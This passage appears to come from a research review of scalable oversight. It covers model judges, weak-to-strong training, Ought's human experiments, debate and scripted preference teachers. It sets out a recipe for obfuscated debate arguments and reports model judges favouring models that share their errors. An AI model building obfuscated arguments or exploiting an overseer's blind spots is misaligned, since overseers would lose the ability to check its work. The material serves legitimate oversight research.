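In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) represent overseers and the systems they oversee with numerical skill ratings like those of chess players. They calculate that with a gap of 400 points between the two, oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in debate but at most 13.5 percent of the time in three other games.

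### Errors that the overseer and assistant share

Two language models have usually trained on much of the same text, so they may get the same questions wrong even before either has trained on the other's output. When they do, the model acting as overseer is likely to approve the other's wrong answers.

Suppose an overseer and an assistant each answer 90 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the overseer is also wrong on about 10 of the assistant's 100 mistakes, and its answers would expose the other 90. If they share 50 mistakes, the overseer can expose only 50. Both models are 90 percent accurate in each case, so their accuracy scores don't distinguish the two cases.

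A measure called error consistency does:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. For two models with 90 percent accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82$ percent. If their errors are independent, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is also 82 percent and $k$ is 0. If half of each model's mistakes are on questions the other also gets wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 90 percent and $k$ is 0.44.

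*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to account for how confident each model is and whether two wrong answers are the same. The researchers then had nine language models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The researchers controlled for accuracy, since more accurate models deserve higher marks, and the pattern remained for all nine judges, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

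Students also gained less when their errors already resembled the supervisor's. Across 12 pairs of weak and strong models on 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. On average, the supervisors got 79.2 percent right, their students 82.5 percent, and strong models trained on correct answers 86.3 percent, which gives a PGR of about 0.46.

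The last of those figures is not a true ceiling, because the weak supervisors knew some things that the strong models did not. On the questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model trained on correct answers got wrong, the student was right 42.2 percent of the time. So the gain came partly from the supervisor's knowledge and partly from what the student already knew. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) likewise treats the similarity between the two models' internal representations as a key factor in the size of the gain.

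Shared errors can therefore make a stand-in look better or worse than a person would. A model judge may be too lenient on a similar assistant, which makes its approval weaker evidence than it seems. But a model supervisor may have less to teach a similar student than a person with different blind spots would. In the 2023 experiments, the weak and strong models had the same general design and pretraining data, which could have reduced the gains.

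Choosing an overseer from another company only partly avoids shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Their results are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and they point out that showing a causal effect would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. The problem is at its worst in the 2023 question-splitting study, where isolated copies of one model played every part. Polling more copies would average out their independent errors but not their shared ones.

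### A judge who has not read the text

To test oversight with current models, researchers need an overseer that is at some disadvantage. They can use a small model, or they can hide information from a capable one. In a common form of debate experiment, only the debaters can read the passage they argue about.

Hiding the passage creates a gap in information. The judge could answer the question if it read the text, so an assistant can often settle the question by quoting the right line. With a gap in ability, the judge can have all the information and still be unable to tell whether the argument is sound. If an assistant writes a long mathematical proof with one subtle mistake, quoting the proof accurately doesn't help a judge that can't follow it.

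The results so far depend heavily on whether the judge has the same information as the debaters. *Human-AI Complementarity* summarizes the debate experiments, including those of Kenton and colleagues, and reports that debate helped judges that lacked information the debaters had. Judges with the same information benefited little, and more rounds of debate didn't help. Success in experiments where the judge can't read the text is therefore weak evidence that debate would help an overseer who lacks the ability to judge the question.

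In the 2018 amplification experiments, the overseer programs lacked information but not ability, since they always had the correct rule for using the facts they received. In the weak-supervisor experiments, the small model gets the same question as the student but is worse at answering it. A person checking a million lines of code would face both problems, because there would be too much to read and some of it would be too hard to understand.

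In some experiments, the overseer has both less ability and less information than the model it oversees. In *Oversight of automated research via summarisation*, a strong model works out the grammar of an invented language from worked examples and writes a short summary. A weaker model, which has not seen the examples, then uses the summary to judge translations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated with 93 percent accuracy, but the study found that being good at translation did not make a model good at writing useful summaries. Giving the judge the original examples too would help separate the two disadvantages, because any remaining errors could not come from missing information.

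### Copying the supervisor and remembering the answer

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments may be too easy. The first is that future systems may imitate their supervisors' errors more readily than the students in these experiments could. A future system trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. If people then train it on their judgments, it may learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small language models.

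Their results fit this concern. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students, even though all of them were trained to reproduce its labels. In early tests with artificial errors, students also did better when the errors were harder to imitate. So a high PGR may arise partly because a small model's mistakes are hard to copy, and human mistakes may be easier. Goel and colleagues measured a different problem, the errors that models share before the student sees any labels.

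The second concern is that many of the test questions, or very similar ones, probably appeared with good human answers in the internet text used to pretrain the student. The weak labels then only have to bring out what the student already learned. On seven representative language tasks, the largest models often did about as well from five correct examples in a prompt as from full training, which suggests that the knowledge was easy to elicit. A system with superhuman abilities would have learned some of them without seeing a person demonstrate them, and a human overseer might find those harder to elicit.

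As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from images without labels. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet, so earlier exposure to labelled answers can't be the whole explanation. The check doesn't address the first concern, because nothing in the stronger model's training had taught it to predict AlexNet's mistakes. To test that concern, they propose using third graders as supervisors, since a language model has had plenty of chances to learn the mistakes they make.

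## What happened when people were given the overseer's job?

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, ran experiments from 2018 to 2020 in which people did the overseer's job. It wanted to know whether a group can answer a hard question when each member sees only a small piece of it. The first trials were informal and had a single user, who split a question and then answered the parts. The user still remembered the original question while answering each part, so these trials couldn't show how much harder the work gets when the person answering a part knows nothing else. Later experiments used several people to find out. They involved no AI assistant, so people also did the work that copies of the assistant would do in amplification.

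### Dividing up reading questions

Ought held seven one-hour online sessions over two months in late 2018. Each had 7 to 10 participants, who came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Software showed each participant one question or subquestion at a time. The participant could answer it or write further subquestions for other people, usually within 90 seconds.

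Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they started. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time, and described the approach as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

The slowness is only weak evidence against iterated amplification, because these participants had no trained assistant and had to work through the whole tree themselves. Ought addressed this by adding participants called oracles, who had unlimited time and all the background information. The oracles directly answered the subquestions that clearly could be split further and left the more doubtful ones to everyone else. Because they supplied answers, whereas a decomposition oracle supplies splits, they roughly played the role of an assistant that has already learned the lower levels of the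 tree.

Ought found that the 90-second time limit forced people to divide the work but also made them frantic, which may have made the questions harder than they needed to be. When someone wrote a bad subquestion, it was hard to tell whether they couldn't think of a better one or just ran out of time. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much text a person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, instead of limiting their time.

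Participants also had to agree on how to work together. Each question came with a time budget, which people could pass on to subquestions. Those who received time had to decide whether to use all of it or return what they couldn't use well. Participants proposed norms for these decisions but did not yet follow them consistently.

### Passing a program from person to person

In Ought's other 2018 experiment, volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and programming. Each person worked for ten minutes and then left their notes and code for the next. They did not have to build a tree of subquestions, because Ought wanted to see how people would divide the work without being told how.

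In total, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, solving four. This result is less bad given how little time they had. At ten minutes each, the attempts came to about 47 hours, or an average of 70 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had fewer than five attempts. The volunteers also differed a lot in skill, and some couldn't have solved these problems alone. To find out how much the handovers hurt performance, Ought would have needed equally skilled people to work alone on the same problems for the same total time.

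Participants usually needed several tries to learn that the group did better when each person made a small contribution and left the work in good order. Helpful habits included restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for finished parts, and keeping a list of next steps. Participants also couldn't be sure that strangers' code was correct, and some of it contained bugs. Each person had only ten minutes, so checking earlier work left less time to continue it.

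### From doing a task to judging an answer

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Tasks hard enough to be interesting needed enormous trees of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. And if an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, people don't need to reproduce that ability by splitting up the task, as long as someone can tell which answers are good.

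The new experiments used album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One defended the right answer and the other tried to trick the judge, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two more conflicting answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way.

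One of these trees ran for more than two months without reaching a decision. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Ought responded by having the two experts agree to explore only one path through the tree.

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played to win. Some interesting tactics did, but many depended on the rules of this game or on music reviews and wouldn't have worked for other questions. Ought concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic should work on strategies full time. This supports the warning by Evans and colleagues that ordinary problem-solving may not produce useful splits.

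Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or clicked the wrong answer, and a single mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought therefore planned to give the same subquestion to several people and have them vote. Voting would remove independent mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the dishonest expert's answer misled most of the voters.

Ought also tried something close to the human predictor H', but trained on real people's decisions instead of a program's. It collected examples of people splitting up estimation problems and trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on them. For example, to estimate how many cells an adult frog has, a person can find the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide. On new problems, the model's steps matched the human ones 15 percent of the time, and it could learn the task only from a highly structured format. A step that doesn't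 match may still be a good one, and GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards. But the result suggests that imitating a person's splits is much harder than imitating a program's few lines of instructions.

### Judging one step of an argument

Ought's most detailed results come from *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), which tested whether people could evaluate an argument when none of them saw all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. Another expert picked quotes from the review to undermine the argument.

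Ought presented each claim in three versions. Depth 0 was the claim alone, and depth 1 added quotes that supported it directly. At depth 2, quotes supported smaller claims, which together supported the main one. A judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true given the evidence. At least four people judged each step. The analysis covers 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

Ought combined the judgments with a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its argument passes and otherwise counts the claim as false. If three smaller claims support the main claim, the judges evaluate four steps, one for the quotes behind each smaller claim and one for the move from the smaller claims to the main one. The rule suits Ought's priority, which was to avoid accepting false claims, but it rejects many true ones. If judges accept each sound step 90 percent of the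 time, independently, a sound argument with four steps passes only 66 percent of the time.

Without an argument, people did no better than chance. When they had to say whether a claim was true, they guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. This matters because it shows that they couldn't get the answers from general knowledge or from how the claims sounded. Arguments improved the results:

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
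|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1, quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2, smaller claims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are biased upward because Ought chose two settings for each row after seeing the data. One setting determined how to combine several people's estimates for a step, and the other how high the combined estimate had to be for the step to pass. The best settings for depth 2 took nearly the lowest estimate for each step and required it to exceed 23 percent, so a single very doubtful judge could cause an argument to be rejected. With other settings, accuracy at depth 2 fell as low as 55 percent. The results also don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, though splitting is meant to help more as arguments get deeper. Some depth-2 judges even had slightly more text to read.

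The results depended so heavily on the settings because people disagreed widely about the same step. People also tended to believe what they read. The average estimate was above 50 percent for most claims, including false ones. Averaging the estimates would have kept this shared error, which is probably why a rule that relied on the most doubtful judge did better.

Ought studied the mistakes at a middle setting, where nine false claims were accepted. In eight cases, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together they sound sufficient, but they don't connect the excitement to the politics. The reviewer was in fact excited about the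 film's artistic treatment of history. The expert on the other side couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals and no quote shows that something is absent.

The overseer program for shortest paths had a ready-made list of checks, whereas a person judging an argument has to work out what evidence it needs before they can notice that some is missing.

Other mistakes came from lost context. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, supported by quotes that called them "kids" and "brats". The whole review makes it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence was spread over perhaps 5,000 characters and the rebuttal could quote only 200. True claims were also harder to defend, because a review may make it obvious that a film is good without any single sentence that conveys it.

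The experts who built the arguments also made mistakes. In the same middle setting, 12 true claims were rejected, and the experts contributed substantially to eight of those rejections, for instance by choosing an ambiguous claim or making a smaller claim too specific. They were Ought employees who chose their own claims and knew the purpose of the experiment, so their arguments might have been worse if someone else had chosen the claims.

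Ought thought many steps were still too complicated and suggested larger trees with simpler steps. But people may not find small steps easy either. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people tried to identify causal links between steps in reasoning written by AI models, and they were right only 29 percent of the time. They got faster during the test without getting less accurate, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the result. A causal link between two steps is different from a valid inference, but an overseer reading a model's work would often want to know about both.

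Evans (2020) shared the results with other AI safety researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai commented that they "do not seem very conclusive" and asked whether they were Ought's last results on the subject, since he could find nothing more recent. His assessment seems right. The experiment showed that people can detect some bad arguments one step at a time, but it was too small and too sensitive to its settings to show how far the approach could go.

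### Summarizing books with a fixed rule

In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, people did only part of the overseer's job. A fixed rule cut each book into about 200 passages, and GPT-3 summarized these, then groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model-written summaries, and OpenAI trained the model on both. Because the rule did all the splitting, the experiment provides no evidence about how well people split tasks.

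Breaking up the task saved a great deal of human work, because a person judging a summary had to read only the short text it was based on. The researchers estimated that having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15 percent got a 5, scores that human-written summaries sometimes got too. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than human ones, and many read like lists of events. The raters disagreed about the relative quality of the model's summaries about a fifth of the time, even after reading the books.

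Some errors came from the way the rule divided the text. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. The researchers also worry about themes that build through many small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, which would leave the theme out of the final summary.

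People could easily miss such errors because the instructions told them to judge a summary only against the text the model had received. Someone reading just that passage might accept the summary's mention of a marriage proposal, and someone judging the next level up would see only summaries. The final summary could therefore be wrong even if everyone followed the instructions. The 2018 puzzles didn't have this problem, since a link between two points stays the same whatever else the context contains.

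Errors also built up from level to level. Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single step. Training on every level of the tree worked no better than training only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suspect that mistakes at the lower levels accumulate and that each round of training gives the higher levels input unlike what they have seen. The training results are discouraging for iterated amplification, which relies on higher levels of the tree to teach the model something new. The researchers also didn't try distilling the process into a single model that reads a book and summarizes it directly.

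Later researchers kept the splitting rule and mostly dropped the human feedback. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) describes how others adapted the method by instructing a language model to summarize each piece and merge the results, with no further training. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify invented facts. As a remedy, they also gave the model relevant passages from the original text at every level. They tested this on 151 sets of court documents and 194 books, each too long for most models to read at once. The summaries were more faithful than those from ordinary merging, which supports the view that lost context caused many of the errors. But Ou and Lapata measured faithfulness with automatic scores, so it is less clear how much better people would find the summaries.

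### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which two people argued for different answers to a physics problem before a judge who knew less physics. Suitable judges were hard to find. Workers from an online platform judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be careful but still need the debaters' help.

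Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or using words ambiguously. But they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, while neither debater knew where. They call this an obfuscated argument. The recipe is roughly this:

1. Take the false answer that you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong.
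3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and repeat.

Let F be the false answer and A a claim with an even chance of being true. The debater asserts A, and also asserts that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it's the second, because a true claim can't imply a false one. If A is false, it's the first. Nobody can tell which, because nobody knows whether A is true. The debater then splits each statement into two more in the same way, and exactly one of the resulting statements is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and a judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2 percent chance of finding the false one.

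An honest argument can look just like a dishonest one. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out were also long, with 20 or 30 parts before they were half finished, and a mistake in almost any part could ruin the conclusion. Judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a small point to favour the honest side, which the researchers consider too much to expect. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99 percent certain, the chance that they are all right is only 37 percent. So when the honest debater objects that there must be an error somewhere, the objection sounds like what a dishonest debater would say about a correct argument.

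Barnes and Christiano believe this may be an important limit on iterated amplification too. In the discussion under their post, the explanation is that an overseer may choose a split that contains questions the assistant can't answer. Their example of a number too large to factor shows how this could happen. An overseer who wants to know whether the number is prime might ask whether it has any prime factor below some value X, and then whether it has any above X. The split is logically sound. But the assistant can't find the factors, so it may answer no to both, and the overseer then wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Both answers look reasonable and the overseer combined them correctly. (In this particular case there is a well-known quick test for primes, so a better split exists.)

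People who split questions about transit or network security have no guarantee that every subquestion will lead to something the assistant can learn. An experiment can't reveal this problem if its decomposition oracle was designed to provide that guarantee. Christiano and colleagues used such an oracle in 2018, and each of their puzzles eventually came down to lookups.

The problem could be rarer in amplification, because the debaters were trying to win, while an overseer has no reason to choose a confusing split on purpose. Barnes and Christiano also did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. But they were able to build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and an overseer who doesn't know what the assistant knows might choose a bad split by accident.

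Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each a probability. To win, the prover must identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can locate the flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover can no longer win with an argument that nobody can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as its opponent. They have since corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

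The solution works by rejecting some correct arguments. An honest prover can count on winning only if it splits the main claim into smaller ones whose probabilities can change slightly without changing the conclusion. Long arguments that need near certainty at every step, like many of the honest ones in the physics debates, seem likely to fail this condition. The proof also replaces human judgment with a function that returns a fixed yes or no to any question, whereas real judges gave widely different answers about film reviews.

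### The failures that people showed

Better experiments could reduce some of these failures. Longer sessions would relieve the time pressure, and a permanent team could practise and agree on norms. Lost context is harder to fix, because the method depends on each person seeing only a piece of the task. Researchers could add some of the failures to a program on purpose, but the programs of 2018 had none of them:

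| Failure | Where people showed it | Why the 2018 programs did not |
|---|---|---|
| Poor splitting | Strategies that suited only one game; badly built arguments about film reviews | The author wrote a correct rule in advance |
| Lost context | "Kids" read as high-school students; an invitation to dance read as a proposal of marriage | Each lookup returned a fact that meant the same in any context |
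| Inconsistency | Widely different estimates for the same step | The same rule applied every time |
| Missed omissions | Acceptance of the claim about the film banned in China | The rule listed every fact to look up |
| Time pressure | Frantic work in 90-second turns | The program always finished its procedure |
| Lack of practice | Several attempts before people learned to work in a relay | The rule was complete before training began |
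| Lack of shared norms | No settled practice on returning unused time | One program made every decision |

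## Can human error be built into a stand-in?

Researchers can give a stand-in overseer mistakes on purpose. Random slips are the easiest kind to add, and some arithmetic shows how much damage they can do. Suppose a question splits in two, each half splits in two again, and so on for four rounds. The overseer then makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decisions, one for each question in the tree. If each decision has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and a single wrong decision spoils the final answer, the chance of failure is

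$$1 - 0.99^{31} \approx 27\%.$$

In a tree with ten rounds of splitting and 2,047 decisions, failure is almost certain.

Taking a vote at each decision helps a great deal. If three overseers decide separately and the majority wins, the decision is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. With an error rate of ε, the chance of that is

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3,$$

or about 0.03 percent when ε is 1 percent. The tree of 31 decisions then fails less than 1 percent of the time. The larger tree still fails 46 percent of the time, but five voters per decision bring that down to 2 percent.

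Voting doesn't remove errors that all the overseers share. Suppose half of each overseer's mistakes are shared in this way. With three voters, the small tree fails about 15 percent of the time, and adding more voters cannot bring that below 14 percent. An experimenter who adds only independent mistakes is therefore adding the kind that is easiest to remove.

### Voting without a single right answer

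A majority vote depends on overseers who are right giving the same answer. They do when asked where an item ends up after 13 steps of a permutation. But three careful people could write three different good subquestions about a transit system, and none would have a majority.

Paul Christiano worked on this problem in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. The aim is to take a decision-maker that usually works and build one that works significantly more often. He saw it as a complement to ordinary amplification, which makes a system more capable but less reliable, because each answer depends on more decisions. His proposal for a single decision goes like this:

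1. Three copies of the decision-maker discuss what to do.
2. Each copy proposes an action.
3. Each copy votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Two copies rarely fail at once, so the main case to consider is one bad proposal and two good ones. If each copy fails 1 percent of the time, this happens in about 2.9 percent of decisions. A random pick would choose the bad proposal a third of the time, for an overall failure rate of about 1 percent, no better than a single copy. If the two sound copies let the bad proposal through only a tenth of the time, the overall rate falls to about 0.3 percent. The gain therefore depends on whether a sound copy can recognize a good proposal it did not write. Christiano gives an extreme case with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies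 with good answers can't recognize one another's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 percent.

Tasks with several steps are harder because the copy that wins the first vote may have had a plan in mind, and the other two can't check its next step without knowing the plan. Christiano's answer is that the copies must agree on shared notes from which any of them could continue. An overseer who writes one subquestion after another would need such notes, since the third subquestion depends on the reasons for the first two. Discussion also takes time away from the task, and a faulty copy that is much more capable than the others could steer the result. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that the gain in reliability would be worth the loss in capability.

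The scheme also assumes that failure is unlikely on every question. A reader of the proposal objected that voting makes failure more likely on any question where an overseer usually fails. Suppose an overseer gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong on average. If the chance of error is 10 percent on every question, a vote among three copies reduces the 100 mistakes to 28. But suppose 900 questions are easy, with an error rate of 2 percent, and 100 are hard, with an error rate of 82 percent. The overseer still makes 100 mistakes on average, 18 on the easy questions and 82 on the hard ones. Voting cuts the 18 to about 1 but raises the 82 to 91.

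Christiano treats questions that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. He suggested showing each copy only small, processed pieces of the input, so that no copy sees a whole misleading argument. He later concluded that this can't work on its own.

The objection matters when building errors into a stand-in, because voting most improves an overseer that is equally likely to get any question wrong. Voting would look much less useful if the errors clustered on particular questions, as human errors did when most of Ought's judges overlooked the same missing evidence.

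### Overseer failures in the 2018 code

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, wanted to measure the effects of an overseer's mistakes during training. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he asked under what conditions amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and whether iterated amplification needs a separate step to restore reliability. He planned to add overseer failures to the code from the 2018 experiments and to convert that code from copying answers to reinforcement learning, in which X, the assistant, trains to get high scores from the overseer.

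Reinforcement learning might cope with random failures without any extra step. Christiano argues that if the overseer fails 1 percent of the time, the average score of any answer changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an answer that deserves 0.2 will still score far below one that deserves 0.9. This argument depends on the failures being spread across answers. If the overseer always gives one bad answer full marks, X can learn to give that answer every time, however rarely it came up before.

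Möhn began with a tiny version of the 2018 model on easy tasks, with little data and short training runs, so that he could find his own errors quickly. In one result, which he called encouraging, X learned to be more reliable than $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, the combined system that trained it. His other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his mistakes.

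Möhn's project ended before he could answer his main question. Christiano had funded nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn wrote that his results "weren't obviously good enough" to persuade Christiano to continue, and two other funds rejected his applications. One favourable result from a tiny model on easy tasks is weak evidence, and Möhn warned that the experiments yielded few insights.

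### Random lapses and learnable ones

A student can become more reliable than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. In the permutation example from the 2018 puzzles, the 13th power of σ sends 1 to 7, and an overseer who forgets the final lookup returns 2 instead. Suppose the overseer forgets it on a random tenth of the questions with odd powers. Nothing in a question shows whether the overseer will forget, so the best X can do is to give the right answer a probability of 90 percent and the answer without the lookup 10 percent. If X then returns its most probable answer, it is right every time. (If X instead picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it would reproduce the overseer's error rate.)

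Suppose the overseer forgets the lookup whenever the power is 13, and never otherwise. X can easily learn this pattern and will treat "13th power" as meaning the 12th. In the 2018 mix of training questions, the random lapses would affect 5 percent of questions and the lapses on 13 only 2.5 percent, yet the overseer with fewer mistakes would produce the worse student. In later work on weak supervisors, EleutherAI notes that a more capable model could likewise predict its training data better by learning its supervisors' inaccuracies.

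If X removes random errors, it also keeps them from building up. Suppose the overseer gets 10 percent of its decisions wrong and each question depends on two subanswers. If X reproduces every error in its training data, 10 percent of answers are wrong at the lowest level, 27 percent at the next and 52 percent at the one after that. If X removes the errors at each level, the overseer always receives correct subanswers and its error rate stays at 10 percent. For this to work, the right answer has to be more common in the training data than any single wrong one. With 64 possible answers, the wrong ones may be spread out enough that the right one is still the most common even if it makes up less than half of the data. On a yes-or-no question, there is only one wrong answer, so more than half of the data must be right.

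Christiano and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2018, when X was always less accurate than its teacher, $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$. The two findings are compatible because X can lose accuracy through incomplete learning and gain it by removing its teacher's random errors. In the permutation puzzle, the 2018 program made no random errors, so X had little random error to remove. Suppose incomplete learning leaves X wrong on 2 percent of questions. X is then less accurate than a perfect teacher. But if the teacher makes random errors on 5 percent of questions, X can still get 98 percent right while the teacher gets 95.

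In 2018, Christiano and colleagues also measured X's accuracy where it was weakest, on the most difficult puzzles X had reached so far, and accuracy dropped each time the puzzles got bigger. On Möhn's easy tasks, incomplete learning would have left a smaller gap. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by running the full 2018 system with random and systematic mistakes side by side.

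### Robot teachers with scripted faults

Researchers have tested scripted mistakes more thoroughly in preference learning, where a teacher chooses the better of two short clips of a simulated robot. A network learns from many such choices to predict a reward for any behaviour, and the robot learns to maximise that reward. The teacher judges behaviour but doesn't split tasks into smaller ones, so these tests cover only part of the overseer's job.

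Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote programs that play the teacher with particular human-like faults. Earlier work had mostly used a perfect teacher, which they considered unrealistic. Each of their programs knows the task's true reward, and the researchers use the same reward to measure how well the robot does in the end. The probability that the teacher prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ is

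$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{e^{\beta R_i} + e^{\beta R_j}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,n-t}\, r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$, and $n$ is the number of steps in the clip. The number β sets how consistently the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows the teacher approaches perfect consistency. The number γ sets how much the earlier steps count, and at γ = 1 all steps count equally.

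The researchers changed one setting at a time and trained robots on two walking tasks and two tasks with a robotic arm:

| Teacher | Rule | How well the robots learned |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the clip with more reward | Fairly well |
| Noisy | β = 1, so close comparisons go wrong most often | Often poorly |
| Mistaken | Reverses a random 10 percent of its choices | Often poorly |
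| Skipping | Gives no answer when neither clip earns much | Fairly well, and better than with the perfect teacher on a hard walking task |
| Undecided | Declares a tie when the clips earn nearly the same | Fairly well, and better than with the perfect teacher on a hard walking task |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9, so each step counts 10 percent less than the next | Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion |

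The noisy teacher makes more mistakes when the two clips have similar rewards. With β = 1, it picks the better clip 73 percent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95 percent when they differ by 3. The mistaken teacher is as likely to reverse an obvious choice as a close one. The short-sighted teacher gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65 percent of the weight, so it rates a robot that stumbles early and recovers almost as highly as one that walks well throughout.

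A teacher who declines to choose can be better than a perfect one. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips enters the data as a clear preference, although it gives almost no information about how to walk. The result suggests that an overseer should be able to answer "I can't tell". The 2018 program for shortest paths already had a similar option, the reply "?".

The poor results with the mistaken teacher seem to contradict the idea that random errors wash out. The difference is probably due in large part to the amount of data. The walking robots learned from 500 to 2,000 choices and the robotic arms from 10,000 to 20,000, whereas X was trained on millions of answers in 2018. The system also selected pairs of clips on which three versions of its reward network disagreed, and with so few choices there may be little other data to correct a wrong one. The robot then searches for whatever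 behaviour the network rewards most, so it can exploit the network's learned errors. Training the network to be less certain of each label, a standard remedy, helped only marginally.

Random errors have a good chance of canceling out when the model X learns to copy answers from a huge supply of easily produced data, but a much smaller chance when it maximizes a score learned from a few thousand human judgments. This difference matters for iterated amplification because Christiano and colleagues expect X to be trained on scores in many important uses.

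*B-Pref* had no human teachers, so it can't show whether 10 percent is a realistic rate of mistakes or whether real people's short-sightedness resembles γ = 0.9. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of their scripted teachers models real behaviour exactly. Later work has still used these teachers as a test, including *RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy preferences. Using the same teachers makes methods easier to compare, but a method that copes with their faults may still fail on faults that are harder to script.

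### Making a language model less consistent

Unlike hand-written programs, language models make mistakes without added noise, but they can be too consistent to imitate a group of people.

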